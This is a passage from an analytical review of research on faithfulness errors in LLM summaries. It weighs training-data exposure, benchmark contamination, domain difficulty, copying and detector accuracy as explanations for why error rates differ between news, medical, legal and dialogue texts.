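| SummaC-Conv | 0.59 | 0.30 | 0.06 |

All four metrics performed moderately well on news, poorly on bills and were almost useless on medical papers. The researchers note that the medical papers contained too few errors for a reliable test. The experts' disagreements probably also lowered the metrics' performance, because no metric can closely match labels on which two attorneys differ. Still, researchers who compared domains using only one of these metrics could mistake a change in the metric's accuracy for a change in the models' faithfulness.

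### Two estimates of exposure

OpenAI has not published GPT-3.5's training data, so the researchers needed a proxy for exposure. They gave each model only the title of a document and asked for "a comprehensive overview" of the topic. They then calculated how much of the original document the overview reproduced, using a measure called ROUGE-L recall:

$$R = \frac{\mathrm{LCS}(a, o)}{|a|}$$

Here $|a|$ is the number of words in the document $a$, and $\mathrm{LCS}(a, o)$ is the length of the longest series of words that appears in the same order, with gaps allowed, in both $a$ and the overview $o$. Both models scored higher on news than on the other domains, which the researchers took as a sign of greater exposure to news.

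Document length could produce the same result. The shared series cannot be longer than the overview, so $R$ can be at most $|o|/|a|$. If sentences average 20 words and every overview has 300 words, a news article of 26 sentences has about 530 words and can score at most 0.57. A medical paper of 80 sentences can score at most 0.19, even if the model has memorized it. Real overviews score well below these limits, but much of the overlap is common words such as "the" and "of", and a longer document dilutes that too. Comparing each overview with an equally long extract from every document would remove the advantage of shorter documents. Running the test on documents published after the models' training would also show how much overlap arises without any exposure.

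The second proxy was a search of C4, the dataset Google used to train the T5 models, including the one behind Flan-T5. The researchers chose key terms from each title by hand and counted the pages that contained all of them. News titles again matched the most pages. But adding a term can reduce the number of matching pages and never increase it, and the title of a medical paper may contain several rare technical terms where a headline has a famous name and a common verb. The result therefore depends on how many terms the researchers chose and how specialised they were. Zhang and colleagues avoided this choice by averaging the counts of all sequences of one to five words in each text.

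These searches also count pages about individual stories, bills and papers, not each domain's share of the corpus. C4 contains plenty of specialised text. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) found in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* that a significant portion of it came from US government websites, and that its 25 largest sources included the scientific publishers PLOS, Frontiers and Springer as well as newspapers. A model could learn a lot from these sources about how medical papers are written without reading anything about a particular trial.

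News scores highest on both proxies, and it probably does receive more coverage on the web than individual bills or medical papers. But the proxies' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both may be biased in the same direction.

### News articles the models had seen before

Some of the test articles themselves were probably in the models' training data. Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for the reference summaries in XSum's test set and found 15.49 per cent of them word for word, ignoring capitals and punctuation.

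The evidence for GPT-3.5 is less direct. *Time Travel in LLMs* (Golchin and Surdeanu, 2023) tested a June 2023 version of the model on ten items from each of 14 parts of well-known data sets, giving it the beginning of each item and asking it to write the rest. Human judges found signs that the model had been exposed to only one part, XSum's test set, where at least two completions nearly matched the originals. The researchers' best automatic method missed these matches.

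*Estimating Contamination via Perplexity* (Li, 2023) measured how well GPT-3 and three LLaMA models predicted XSum's text. For comparison, Li used older BBC articles that had probably been in the training data and articles from June 2023 that could not have been. All four models showed signs of having memorised XSum, and the largest LLaMA model predicted it even better than the older articles. Some of the gap between XSum and the June 2023 articles may be due to unfamiliar events in the newer articles rather than memorisation. None of these three studies examined PubMed or BillSum, so they do not establish that the news articles were more familiar than the medical and legal documents.

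Prior exposure is especially important for XSum because of how the dataset was built. *Reducing Quantity Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2020) explains that XSum uses the opening sentence of each BBC article as the reference summary and only the rest as the source document. Opening sentences often give people's full names and state where and when something happened. A model that has memorized the complete article could restore these details, and the experts would correctly mark them as extrinsic errors. The details would then come from stored knowledge, but the cause would be exposure to that one article, not to news in general. A model that hasn't memorized the article may invent details instead, which is perhaps how Silberman became "Jeffrey".

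Flan-T5's fine-tuning may also have contributed to its hallucinations. Tam and colleagues note that it included summarising articles from both XSum and CNN/DailyMail, so the model had already been trained on this kind of news. When they checked the reference summaries, they had to edit roughly 90 per cent of those from XSum to make them faithful, compared with 30 per cent of those from CNN/DailyMail. Most of the edits removed or changed details that were absent from the article. In a later test on XSum articles, Flan-T5 preferred a faithful summary to an unfaithful one less often than models without this training did. Tam and colleagues suggest that the faulty examples could be the cause.

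Flan-T5 may therefore add details to news summaries because it was fine-tuned on examples that did so. Google's choice of fine-tuning tasks would then explain the model's errors better than the amount of news in the pretraining corpus. GPT-3.5 showed a similar pattern across domains, but OpenAI has not disclosed whether its training included such examples. Separate error rates for XSum and CNN/DailyMail would help test this explanation, because CNN/DailyMail articles keep their opening sentences and XSum articles do not, but the paper reports only a combined figure for news.

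### From three domains to a general claim

Three domains are too few to establish a relationship between exposure and errors, even with perfect measurements. If the two were unrelated, the most familiar domain would still have the most errors by chance in one study out of three. News, bills and medical papers also differ in many ways besides familiarity, including how hard they are to summarise.

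The selection of medical papers adds to the problem. GPT-3.5 could handle only a limited amount of text, so the researchers excluded documents of 4,096 tokens or more. This left about 22,000 news articles, almost all of the two test sets, which contain 22,824 articles according to *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization* (2021). It left only about 200 medical papers from a much larger collection, for which *UniSumm and SummZoo* (2022) lists 119,924 training articles. The 4 per cent error rate therefore applies to unusually short papers, which may be easier to summarise than typical ones. The researchers also used only one prompt for all the summaries, and another might have changed the rates by different amounts in different domains.

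Ramprasad and colleagues could have run a better test with the same data. They had a familiarity score and an error rate for each document, so they could have checked whether the models made more errors on the more familiar articles within news, which would have kept the format and the experts the same. They report within-domain correlations for copying but not for exposure. They have released their annotations, so other researchers could run the analysis without hiring experts again.

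The study found that summaries were less accurate in more common domains, but the paper's introduction doesn't give this direction. The researchers write there only that a domain's prevalence in the training data "may correlate with the factuality of summaries", which a reader could easily take to mean the opposite. They call their explanation of the cause speculation and their evidence on exposure preliminary.

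### No replication on current models

As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a repeat of this test on current models. The closest follow-ups measure something else or leave out exposure.

For *GenAudit* (2024), Krishna, Wallace and colleagues, several of whom also worked on the original study, had annotators check summaries by eight models. The annotators found that 4.5 per cent of words were unsupported in summaries of XSum news articles, 2.7 per cent in those of conversations between doctors and patients, and 4.9 per cent in those of Reddit posts. The rate was again higher for news than for medicine, but no higher than for the Reddit posts, which are personal anecdotes whose details a model is unlikely to know. Rates varied much more between models, from 1.1 per cent for GPT-3.5 to 21.8 per cent for Falcon-7B.

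More recent work has not settled the question. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* (2025) scores faithfulness in six domains, including news and medical literature, but does not relate the scores to how often each domain appears in training data. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Zero-Shot Scientific Summarisation* (2025) assumes the opposite, that models are more likely to hallucinate about scientific abstracts because the abstracts lie outside their knowledge, but does not test this assumption.

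Bhatnagar, Bindal and colleagues (2026), in *Reexamining zero-shot summarization*, used news, medical papers and court cases, which are close to the original domains. But they measured how much a model's summaries of the same document vary from one attempt to the next. In one demonstration, a Llama model summarised a single CNN/DailyMail article 100 times with identical settings. The summaries' similarity to the reference summary ranged from 0.41 to 0.71, where 1 is the highest score. A replication would need several summaries of each document, because a single one may not be typical of the model.

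## How much unsupported content in summaries comes from stored knowledge

Ramprasad and colleagues suspected that the extra errors in news summaries came from knowledge stored in the models' weights. But a model can also write an unsupported sentence because it misread the article or invented a plausible detail. The intrusion hypothesis can be true only if a good share of hallucinations, here meaning statements the document does not support, come from stored knowledge.

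A detail that a summary adds to its source is more likely to come from stored knowledge if it is true, appears in the training data, or matches a bias the model shows when it has no document. Each sign can be misleading. For example, invented details are sometimes true by luck, and a large corpus contains almost any short phrase. The evidence is clearest for biases because researchers can test them by experiment.

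### Nationalities inferred from names

Ladhak, Durmus and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Pre-Training Biases Propagate to Downstream Tasks?*, took the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies, which state the person's nationality. They replaced each person's name with that of someone from another country, left the rest unchanged, and counted how often a summary gave the nationality associated with the new name instead of the one in the text.

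One biography described Antoine Richard, a former athlete from France who had won the French 100 metres title five times. When the name was changed to Naoki Tsukahara, the summarisation model BART wrote that the athlete was born in Tokyo to a Japanese father and a French mother.

To measure the models' biases, the researchers used the versions that had not yet been trained to summarise. They had them complete the sentence "[Name] is a citizen of" and checked whether the most probable country was the right one. The table gives the results for BART and a second model, PEGASUS, in per cent.

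| Origin of the new name | BART: wrong nationality in summary | BART: country guessed from name | PEGASUS: wrong nationality in summary | PEGASUS: country guessed from name |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Americas | 2.8 | 14.3 | 0.6 | 12.3 |
| Africa | 3.7 | 35.3 | 1.6 | 15.7 |
| Europe | 13.1 | 54.5 | 1.4 | 18.5 |
| Asia | 27.1 | 71.2 | 4.6 | 44.0 |

Across the 15 countries in the study, the rank correlation between the two measures was about 0.8 for both models. Only the name had changed, so the name must have caused the new nationality to appear. The models had probably learned which kinds of name go with which country, rather than remembering the individuals. Names from outside Wikipedia gave a similar pattern, with rates of 26 per cent for China and 32 per cent for Vietnam but only 4 per cent for Germany and 2 per cent for France.

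This is good evidence that stored associations can override a document, but it does not support a simple link between exposure and errors. English-language training text presumably mentions Americans far more often than Vietnamese people, yet names from the Americas caused the fewest errors. Ladhak and colleagues suggest that some Asian languages may be more strongly tied to a single country. If so, the errors depend on how reliably a name predicts a country, not on how often the name occurs. Suppose a corpus contains a million mentions of people called Smith, 40 per cent of them American, and a thousand mentions of people called Nguyen, 90 per cent of them Vietnamese. A model would then be more likely to infer a nationality from Nguyen, even though the name is rarer.

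Later training affected how much of the bias reached the summaries. The models in the table were trained to summarise on XSum, whose reference summaries often contain details missing from the article. BART made fewer of these errors when trained on CNN/DailyMail or *New York Times* articles instead, but the errors still correlated strongly with its biases (0.91 and 0.94). Training only a small set of added weights on XSum, rather than the whole model, cut BART's overall rate of these errors from 12.9 to 6.7 per cent. PEGASUS probably made fewer errors than BART partly because it copied more from the articles, in runs averaging 8.5 words compared with BART's 2.

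The experiment cannot show how many errors in ordinary summaries arise this way. In most real biographies, the name and nationality match, so the same association would lead the model to the right answer. Both models are also much older and smaller than those in use today.

### True statements that the document does not support

In FaithBench, Bao and colleagues labelled errors by hand in 750 summaries, written by ten models from the same 75 passages. They labelled true additions "benign", along with statements based on common sense or reasoning that a reader would find acceptable. Each summary took the label of its worst error. On average, the worst error was benign in about 10 per cent of summaries, while 57 per cent contained a clear error that was not benign. The benign figure ranged from 5 per cent for Gemini 1.5 Flash and Phi-3-mini to 21 per cent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

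The researchers chose passages on which automatic error detectors disagreed, so these rates are not typical of ordinary use. The method also misses true additions in any summary that contains a worse error. Not every benign addition comes from memory, either. Writing "Joe Biden" where the passage has "President Biden" requires a stored fact, but a model could infer another of the researchers' examples, that a university has a diverse student body, from the figures in the passage.

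Ding, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness*, defined the category more strictly. If $D$ is the document, $E$ is knowledge of the outside world and $s$ is a summary sentence, they call the sentence "out-dependent" when

$$D \nvDash s \quad \text{and} \quad E \cup D \vDash s$$

A summary sentence is out-dependent if the document alone does not imply it but the document and outside knowledge together do. Annotators had to cite a reliable web page for each such sentence. They checked 2,044 sentences from summaries of FaithBench passages, including new summaries by GPT-5, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-8B. About 9 per cent of the sentences were out-dependent and 15 per cent were unfaithful, meaning they contradicted the document or had no support anywhere. True additions therefore made up a little over a third of the sentences that contradicted the document or went beyond it.

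The share was probably higher for GPT-5. It was unfaithful in 6 per cent of its sentences, but another 16 per cent fell into a "not sure" group. Across all models, that group consisted almost entirely of out-dependent sentences. If GPT-5's group had the same makeup, about 70 per cent of its departures from the document were true. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, was unfaithful in 32 per cent of its sentences and had a smaller "not sure" group than GPT-5, so at most a third of its departures were true. As models improve, errors may become rarer while true additions remain. The prompt told all the models to use only the passage.

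The published examples differ in how strongly they suggest memory:

- A passage mentioned the 46th year of the Booker Prize, and the summary correctly dated the prize to 2014. A model is unlikely to guess the right year by luck, so it probably used stored knowledge.
- A summary described a factory explosion in July 2013 as the plant's last one. This was true, but a model could have written it simply because the passage mentioned no later one.
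- An article reported that the golfer Jack Nicklaus had collected his sixth green jacket, and the summary stated that he had won the Masters Tournament six times. The model had to know that the winner receives a green jacket.

The golf example makes it harder to choose between the two hypotheses. The model used its knowledge to interpret the article correctly, as the help hypothesis predicts, but a strict annotator would count the result as an extrinsic error, as the intrusion hypothesis predicts. News and sports reports rely heavily on this kind of shared knowledge, so annotators could mark more extrinsic errors in a familiar domain partly because the model understands it better.

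### Additions outside summarisation

Models add much more unsupported content when the task is open-ended. *When Context Leads but Parametric Memory Follows in Large Language Models* gave nine models between 2 and 50 facts at a time from 200 Wikipedia articles, with the prompt "With this information, tell me about" the topic. The facts agreed with what the models had probably learned. With 50 facts, 28 to 34 per cent of the sentences in eight models' answers were not supported by the supplied text. For the ninth model, Phi-3, the figure was 51 per cent. GPT-4o, for example, was given four facts about the Boeing 717 and added that the aircraft could carry up to 117 passengers.

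These figures are too high to apply to summaries, because asking a model to tell someone about an aircraft partly invites it to add information. When the researchers changed the prompt to "Using the provided context only" on 20 of the topics, very few additions remained. This does not fully agree with the results of Ding and colleagues, whose models made true additions despite a similar instruction. In the Wikipedia test, an automatic classifier decided which sentences the text supported, and it may have missed additions that a person would have caught.

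A smaller test in the same paper used the university protests of April 2024, which were probably not in the models' training data. Given 50 facts about the protests, the models added little of their own, whereas about a third of their sentences on the Wikipedia topics were additions. The intrusion hypothesis predicts this difference, but the test covered only one topic. When given only two facts, some models still added details that were not in the text, so a lack of exposure did not always prevent additions.

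### Searching the training data for the source

If a model took an addition from its training data, a search of the corpus should find it. *HALoGEN* tested this with OLMo 7B Instruct, whose training corpus is public. Of 50 unfaithful statements in the model's summaries of news articles, 46 per cent were extrinsic errors, and nearly a third of these added information about time, like the "2016" in the Goldsmith summary. For each addition that contained a checkable fact, *HALoGEN* examined ten relevant documents from the corpus and found no evidence for it. Ten documents are a very small sample of the corpus, so the facts may still be there, but the result fits invention at least as well as memory.

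Even a successful search would not have shown that the content came from stored knowledge. In text simplification, a related task, about two thirds of the invented terms that the researchers could check occurred in training data. But a term can occur thousands of times in a corpus without any connection to the text the model is simplifying.

Models also cannot always recall facts that appear in their training corpus. When the researchers asked models where American senators had studied, without supplying a document, the models often named the wrong university. For the Llama models, the correct university was often in C4, which the researchers used as a stand-in for the models' undisclosed training data. Counts of training documents can therefore overestimate how much stored knowledge a model can add to a summary.

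*HALoGEN* also gives a rough idea of how much extrinsic errors could matter in stronger models. Its main sample has 100 unfaithful statements from ten models that summarised fairly well. Seventeen of these were extrinsic errors, and OLMo made 11 of them. If 46 per cent of OLMo's errors were extrinsic here too, it contributed about 24 of the 100 statements. The other nine models then made 6 extrinsic errors among about 76 statements, or 8 per cent.

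About 3 per cent of GPT-4's statements were unsupported. If 8 per cent of those were extrinsic errors, they made up about 0.24 per cent of all its statements. Doubling the number of extrinsic errors in a familiar domain would raise the total only from 3 to 3.24 per cent. Ramprasad and colleagues found an error rate three times as high in news as in medical papers, and extrinsic errors on this scale could not produce that gap.

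This estimate could be too low for two reasons. First, intrusion can also cause intrinsic errors, as it did when BART replaced a French athlete's nationality. Second, *HALoGEN* used GPT-3.5 to find the unsupported statements before people examined them. Ding and colleagues found that newer language models, tested as judges, usually mislabeled out-dependent sentences as faithful. GPT-3.5 may have done the same, so many true additions may never have reached the sample. This could explain much of the difference between *HALoGEN*'s small share of extrinsic errors and the large share of true additions from GPT-5.

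### Removing weights from a model

Another approach is to remove some of a model's stored knowledge and see whether its summaries become more faithful. In *Investigating Hallucinations in Pruned Large Language Models for Abstractive Summarization* (2024), Chrysostomou, Zhao and colleagues did something close to this by pruning models. Pruning sets the weights that seem least important to zero, usually to reduce the computing resources needed to run a model. They used two methods to prune half the weights in each of five models, which ranged from 7 billion to 70 billion weights. The models then summarised documents from five datasets: three of news articles, one of terms of service and similar contracts, and one of abstracts from medical trials.

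The pruned models' summaries scored higher for faithfulness on three automatic metrics in almost every comparison, and the difference was statistically significant in 284 of 300. People who compared summaries of 100 news articles judged that the original Llama 2 7B had hallucinated more in 31 cases and the pruned version in 14. If pruning had no effect, a split this uneven would occur only about 2 per cent of the time. For Mistral 7B, the counts were 12 and 10, which is no real difference.

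Chrysostomou and colleagues suggest that pruning removes stored knowledge, which makes the model rely more on the document, but they did not measure how much the models could still recall. At the highest level of pruning, the summaries also shared more of their wording with the documents, and a model that copies more has fewer chances to make a mistake of any kind. Across levels of pruning, hallucination scores fell as overlap in wording rose, with correlations as strong as −0.97 for Mistral 7B.

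Copying does not explain the whole pattern. In the Llama 2 models, overlap with the document fell until about 30 per cent of the weights had been pruned and rose above its original level only near 50 per cent. The hallucination scores improved throughout, although most of the improvement came late. The pruned models may also have scored better because their summaries included less, since a summary with fewer claims has fewer that can be wrong. Reviewers judged that the pruned Llama 2 7B had left out more of the important information in 18 cases and the original in 5.

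The intrusion hypothesis also predicts that, if pruning works by removing stored knowledge, it should help most in the domains where models have the most knowledge to add. Readers can check this against the published figures. The table shows the original model's faithfulness score divided by the pruned model's, so a lower number means a larger improvement. It uses one metric, SummaC-ZS, and one version of pruning, and averages the three news datasets.

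| Model | News | Medical trials | Contracts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.53 | 0.71 | 1.01 |
| Llama 2 13B | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.69 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.88 |
| OPT-IML 30B | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

Four of the five models improved most on news, as the hypothesis predicts. But in the study by Ramprasad and colleagues, SummaC-ZS matched expert judgements much better on news than on bills or medical papers, so it may have missed improvements in other domains. HaRiM+, which works differently, did not show the same consistent advantage for news. The news articles were also two to three times as long on average as the contracts, which gave the models more room to change how much they copied.

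Counting true additions by hand before and after pruning would be a better test. If the loss of stored knowledge causes the improvement, details such as the year of the Booker Prize should disappear faster than misreadings. If copying causes it, both should become rarer.

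## Domain difficulty as a rival explanation

Documents in some domains are harder to summarise than those in others. If documents from domains that are rare in training data tend to be harder, models will make more errors in those domains even if exposure has no effect. Domain difficulty would then be a confounder, a factor that affects the outcome (unfaithful summaries) and is associated with the supposed cause (exposure) without being a result of it.

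Several things that vary with domain can change the number of errors that researchers count:

- **Document length.** A long document contains more details to mix up, and facts that belong together may be pages apart.
- **Technical terms and numbers.** A sentence that lists five dosages offers more chances for a slip than a sentence with none.
- **Dialogue or prose.** To summarise a conversation, a model has to keep track of who said what.
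- **Ease of copying.** A sentence from a medical paper can often go straight into a summary, but a line of dialogue rarely can.
- **Summary length.** Each extra statement is another chance to be wrong.
- **Ease of spotting errors.** Annotators and automatic detectors miss more errors in some domains than in others, which changes the count without changing the summaries.

Ramprasad and colleagues compared news articles, bills and medical papers. These differed in length and in how much the models copied from them, so difficulty could explain part of the result.

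### How difficulty can reverse a comparison

Suppose a model summarises 100 documents from a frequent domain, most of them easy, and 100 from a rare domain, most of them hard.

| | Easy documents | Summaries with an error | Hard documents | Summaries with an error | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent domain | 80 | 10% | 20 | 30% | 14% |
| Rare domain | 20 | 5% | 80 | 25% | 21% |

Overall, the model makes errors in 14 per cent of summaries in the frequent domain and 21 per cent in the less frequent one. But among easy documents and among hard ones, its error rate is 5 percentage points higher in the frequent domain. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. A researcher who saw only the totals would accept the help hypothesis, although in this example greater exposure makes summaries less faithful.

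One remedy is to compare the domains as if they had the same mix of easy and hard documents. With an even split, the error rates would be 20 per cent for the frequent domain and 15 per cent for the rare one.

The size of the distortion depends on how much the mixes differ. If $h_F$ and $h_R$ are the shares of hard documents in the frequent and rare domains, the overall difference in percentage points is

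$$\text{frequent} - \text{rare} = 5 - 20\,(h_R - h_F)$$

because exposure adds 5 points and a hard document adds 20. With shares of 0.2 and 0.8, the difference is 5 − 12 = −7. If only 45 per cent of the rare domain's documents were hard, both domains would have an error rate of 14 per cent, and difficulty would hide the effect completely.

Difficulty can also make error rates differ between domains even when exposure has no effect. Suppose the error rates are 10 per cent for easy documents and 30 per cent for hard ones in both domains. With the original mixes of easy and hard documents, the overall error rates are 14 per cent for the frequent domain and 26 per cent for the rare one.

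### Dialogue, prose and the choice of model

*UniSumEval* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2024) compared the faithfulness of summaries in nine domains. Five were prose (news, how-to articles, government reports, medical papers and science fiction) and four were dialogue (everyday conversations, bookings, interviews and meetings). Nine models summarised 25 texts from each domain, and annotators checked every summary sentence. A summary's faithfulness score is the percentage of its sentences without errors.

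The researchers concluded that the type of input, dialogue or prose, mattered more for faithfulness than the domain. They based this on the range of scores, 61.4 to 99.2 for dialogue and 74.7 to 100 for prose. Both of the lowest scores came from one weak model, Flan-T5-Large, so the ranges are weak evidence about models in general.

Averages over all nine models do not support the conclusion. Prose scored about 3 points higher than dialogue, but domains within each type differed by more than 6 points. The prose domains ranged from 89.9 for science fiction to 96.4 for government reports, and the dialogue domains from 85.7 for meetings to 92.5 for bookings. (The paper lists an average of 90.2 for meetings, but the nine models' scores average 85.7.) Input type accounts for about a third of the variation between the nine averages.

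The effect of dialogue also depended on the model. The table averages the scores within each group of models. "Long" domains are those whose texts average more than 900 words.

| Models | Short prose | Long prose | Short dialogue | Long dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART and Flan-T5-Large | 89.0 | 86.4 | 76.9 | 76.7 |
| Four open language models | 90.6 | 92.7 | 92.3 | 89.1 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 2.1 | 96.4 | 98.2 | 98.6 | 94.0 |

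Dialogue seems to have been much harder for the two oldest and smallest models. However, Lee and colleagues used different versions of these models for the two types of text, one fine-tuned on news and the other on chat conversations, so the gap of about 11 points may come partly from the fine-tuning. The three proprietary models did slightly better on short dialogues than on short prose, and did worse on dialogue only when it was long.

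Length alone did not make prose harder to summarise faithfully. The government reports averaged 6,264 words, more than nine times as long as the news articles, yet their summaries had the highest faithfulness score of any domain. Summaries of the longer texts were less complete, including on average 58 per cent of a document's key facts for news, 38 per cent for medical papers and 33 per cent for government reports. Lee and colleagues attribute the low figures for papers and reports partly to specialised terms, but these documents were also much longer than the news articles. Models may leave out difficult details, so domains with similar faithfulness scores can still differ in difficulty.

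The way the researchers chose their texts probably also narrowed the differences between domains. They wanted a demanding test, so they started with 200 texts from each domain and kept 25 on which at least one of the nine models hallucinated, according to an automatic check. Suppose 20 per cent of news articles and 80 per cent of meetings lead at least one model to hallucinate. Random samples would show this difference, but samples containing only such texts would hide much of it.

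### Changing the document and keeping the domain

In one experiment, Lee and colleagues varied the difficulty of documents within a single domain. They replaced details such as places, times and phone numbers in the 25 booking conversations with numbered labels, as companies do to protect customers' privacy. Faithfulness fell by between 1.0 and 3.8 points for all six models tested. GPT-4 Turbo, for example, dropped from 100 to 98. The errors occurred when models filled in the missing details with information that was wrong or absent from the conversation.

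The models' training data contained the same amount of booking dialogue for both versions, so the domain's share of the pretraining data cannot explain the drop. But text full of labels may be rarer in that data than text with real names, in which case the experiment changed exposure to the format as well as difficulty.

### Copying in newer models

Ramprasad and colleagues suggested that their models made few errors on medical papers because they copied so much from the papers. Lee and colleagues measured abstractiveness, the opposite of copying, by averaging the shares of a summary's single words, three-word sequences and five-word sequences that do not appear in the source. The correlation between abstractiveness and faithfulness was −0.24 for BART and Flan-T5-Large, −0.14 for the open language models and 0.05 for the proprietary ones.

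Rewording was therefore associated with slightly more errors in the older models but had no detectable link with errors in the proprietary ones. If this holds more widely, differences in copying are less likely to explain why newer models' error rates differ between domains. However, the correlation of 0.05 is weak evidence, because about 97 per cent of the proprietary models' sentences were faithful, which left little variation in faithfulness to predict.

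### News and medicine in three studies

Many of the same researchers published a second benchmark a year later. *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation of LLM Summarization across Domains and Languages* covers 25 documents from each of six domains, in English and in Chinese translation. The table shows the average faithfulness scores of three proprietary models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) and three open ones (Gemma 2 27B, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 72B).

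| Domain | Proprietary, English | Open, English | Proprietary, Chinese | Open, Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookings | 95.6 | 91.5 | 88.1 | 78.8 |
| Interviews | 89.7 | 88.1 | 81.1 | 84.2 |
| News | 89.4 | 92.6 | 87.7 | 84.8 |
| Government reports | 86.8 | 89.4 | 78.7 | 77.0 |
| Medical papers | 83.6 | 80.6 | 83.0 | 81.7 |
| Meetings | 78.4 | 74.8 | 64.2 | 65.5 |

Bookings and meetings are both dialogues, yet the proprietary models' English scores for them differ by 17 points. The meeting transcripts averaged 547 words and the news articles 504, so length explains little of the low score for meetings. Booking conversations are probably much rarer on the web than news, but the proprietary models summarised them more faithfully. The intrusion hypothesis predicts this, but bookings are also short and state requests and confirmations explicitly, which would make them easier to summarise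 faithfully.

The Chinese scores are hard to interpret. The proprietary models scored 14 points lower in Chinese than in English on meetings but less than 1 point lower on medical papers, even though the documents had the same content in both languages. Greater exposure to English could be one cause. Translation could be another, since the source documents were translations and the annotators judged English translations of the Chinese summaries.

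Both benchmarks and the study by Ramprasad and colleagues used news from CNN/DailyMail and medical papers from PubMed. Ramprasad and colleagues also used news from XSum. The three studies differ on which domain has more errors. The table includes only the benchmarks' results for proprietary models and English texts.

| | Unfaithful sentences in news (%) | Unfaithful sentences in medical papers (%) |
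|---|---|---|
| Ramprasad and colleagues | 13 | 4 |
| Lee and colleagues | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| *Towards Multi-dimensional Evaluation* | 10.6 | 16.4 |

The domains' frequency in training data probably did not change enough between these studies to reverse the order, so something else must have differed, such as the choice of documents, the models' later training or how annotators worked. Document length is unlikely to explain the high medical error rate in the newer benchmark, because its medical papers were shorter on average than those Lee and colleagues used (2,360 words against 3,220).

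The annotation method is a more likely reason. Annotators for the 2024 benchmark saw a language model's verdict on each sentence and its reasoning. This raised their chance-corrected agreement from 0.28 to 0.63, but it may have led them to repeat the model's mistakes. For the newer benchmark, one language model generated an argument that the sentence was faithful, another generated an argument that it was not, and a third gave a tentative verdict. Two experts then rechecked 624 sentences from each benchmark. Balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to performance on faithful and unfaithful sentences, was 80 per cent for the original labels in the 2024 benchmark and 93 per cent for those in the newer one. In the 2024 benchmark, 95 per cent of the wrong labels matched the language model's verdict.

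### When errors are harder to spot

The automatic metrics that Ramprasad and colleagues checked worked far better on news than on medical papers. To see how much such a difference can distort a comparison, write the observed error rate as

$$e_{obs} = s\,e + f\,(1 - e)$$

where $e$ is the true error rate, $s$ is the share of unfaithful sentences that the check catches, and $f$ is the share of faithful sentences that it wrongly flags. Suppose that 10 per cent of sentences are unfaithful in both news and medicine and that there are no false alarms. A check that catches 80 per cent of the errors in news and 40 per cent in medicine would produce observed rates of 8 and 4 per cent. News would appear to have twice as many errors.

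Differences in accuracy of this size are plausible. In the 2024 benchmark, agreement between annotators was 0.63 for news and 0.42 for medical papers, even with the language model's help. Lee and colleagues also compared their labels with the scores of automatic detectors. Scores from G-Eval, a method that asks GPT-4 Turbo to rate a summary, correlated with the annotators' labels at 0.65 on news and −0.14 on medical papers. When the researchers asked the same model about each sentence separately, the correlations were 0.63 and 0.55. Changing how the question is asked could therefore alter a comparison between the two domains.

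Medicine is not always the hardest domain for detectors. On the newer benchmark, the scores of a detector called MiniCheck correlated with annotators' judgments at 0.75 on medical papers, 0.59 on news and 0.36 on bookings. These figures may overstate the detector's accuracy because the benchmark includes mT5, an older model whose English summaries scored only 12 per cent for faithfulness. Summaries that bad are easy to tell from good ones. A correction factor for each domain would have to be estimated separately for each detector and set of models.

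### Summaries of several documents

The largest gap between domains comes from a different task. Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, gave five models two to ten documents at once and asked them to list the points about a particular subtopic. The documents were either news articles or conversations, such as medical appointments and debates. Both kinds averaged about 750 words, so length doesn't explain the gap.

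On average, between 20 and 45 per cent of the points in the models' lists were hallucinated for news, and between 52 and 75 per cent for conversations. The researchers put the gap at 20 to 30 percentage points and suggest that the type of content explains it. The news articles were full of companies, celebrities, dates and figures, whereas the meaning of a remark in a conversation depended more on what the speakers had said before.

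These rates measure something broader than unfaithfulness. Belem and colleagues counted a point as hallucinated if it matched none of the reference points for the subtopic, even if one of the documents supported it. When they examined more than 700 points by hand, they found that most of the errors were failures to follow the instructions, such as including off-topic or repeated information, or points too general to be useful. By this definition, a model that answered a question about a patient's sleep with a true statement about the patient's diet would have hallucinated.

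The scoring also favoured conversations. An automatic judge rated each match as full, partial or absent, and the researchers counted partial matches as correct. They report that a different rule would have changed the results by less than 5 per cent for news but by about 30 per cent for conversations. Descriptions of a conversation can overlap to any degree, unlike the names and figures in news, which either match or don't. The study is good evidence that the conversations were harder for models to summarise as instructed, but it does not establish how many more unsupported statements the models made about them.

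### Vectara's leaderboard

The largest of these tests comes from Vectara, a company that sells software for detecting and correcting hallucinations. In late 2025, it relaunched its leaderboard with more than 7,700 articles in ten categories: technology, stocks, sports, science, politics, medicine, law, finance, education and business. The articles are not public. Each model is instructed to summarise each passage using only the information in it, in less than a fifth of its length. Vectara's own detector gives each summary a score between 0 and 1, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that score below 0.5.

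The company has a commercial interest in the results, since it sells the detector and offers it to readers at the end of its announcement. *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (2025), which describes Vectara's own work, cites limitations of current detection methods as the reason for developing a different judge, a language model that consults human-labelled examples of hallucinations. Ding and colleagues found that language models used as judges often accept additions to a source as faithful when they are true. If Vectara's detector does the same, it will miss the errors that the intrusion hypothesis predicts in familiar domains.

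Vectara divided the articles into 3,792 of low complexity and 3,939 of high complexity. Hallucination rates were consistently higher for the complex articles and generally rose with length. Average rates also differed consistently between categories, but Vectara reported the effects of category, complexity and length separately. If law articles were longer and more complex than sports articles, for example, a higher rate for law would not show that the subject itself mattered.

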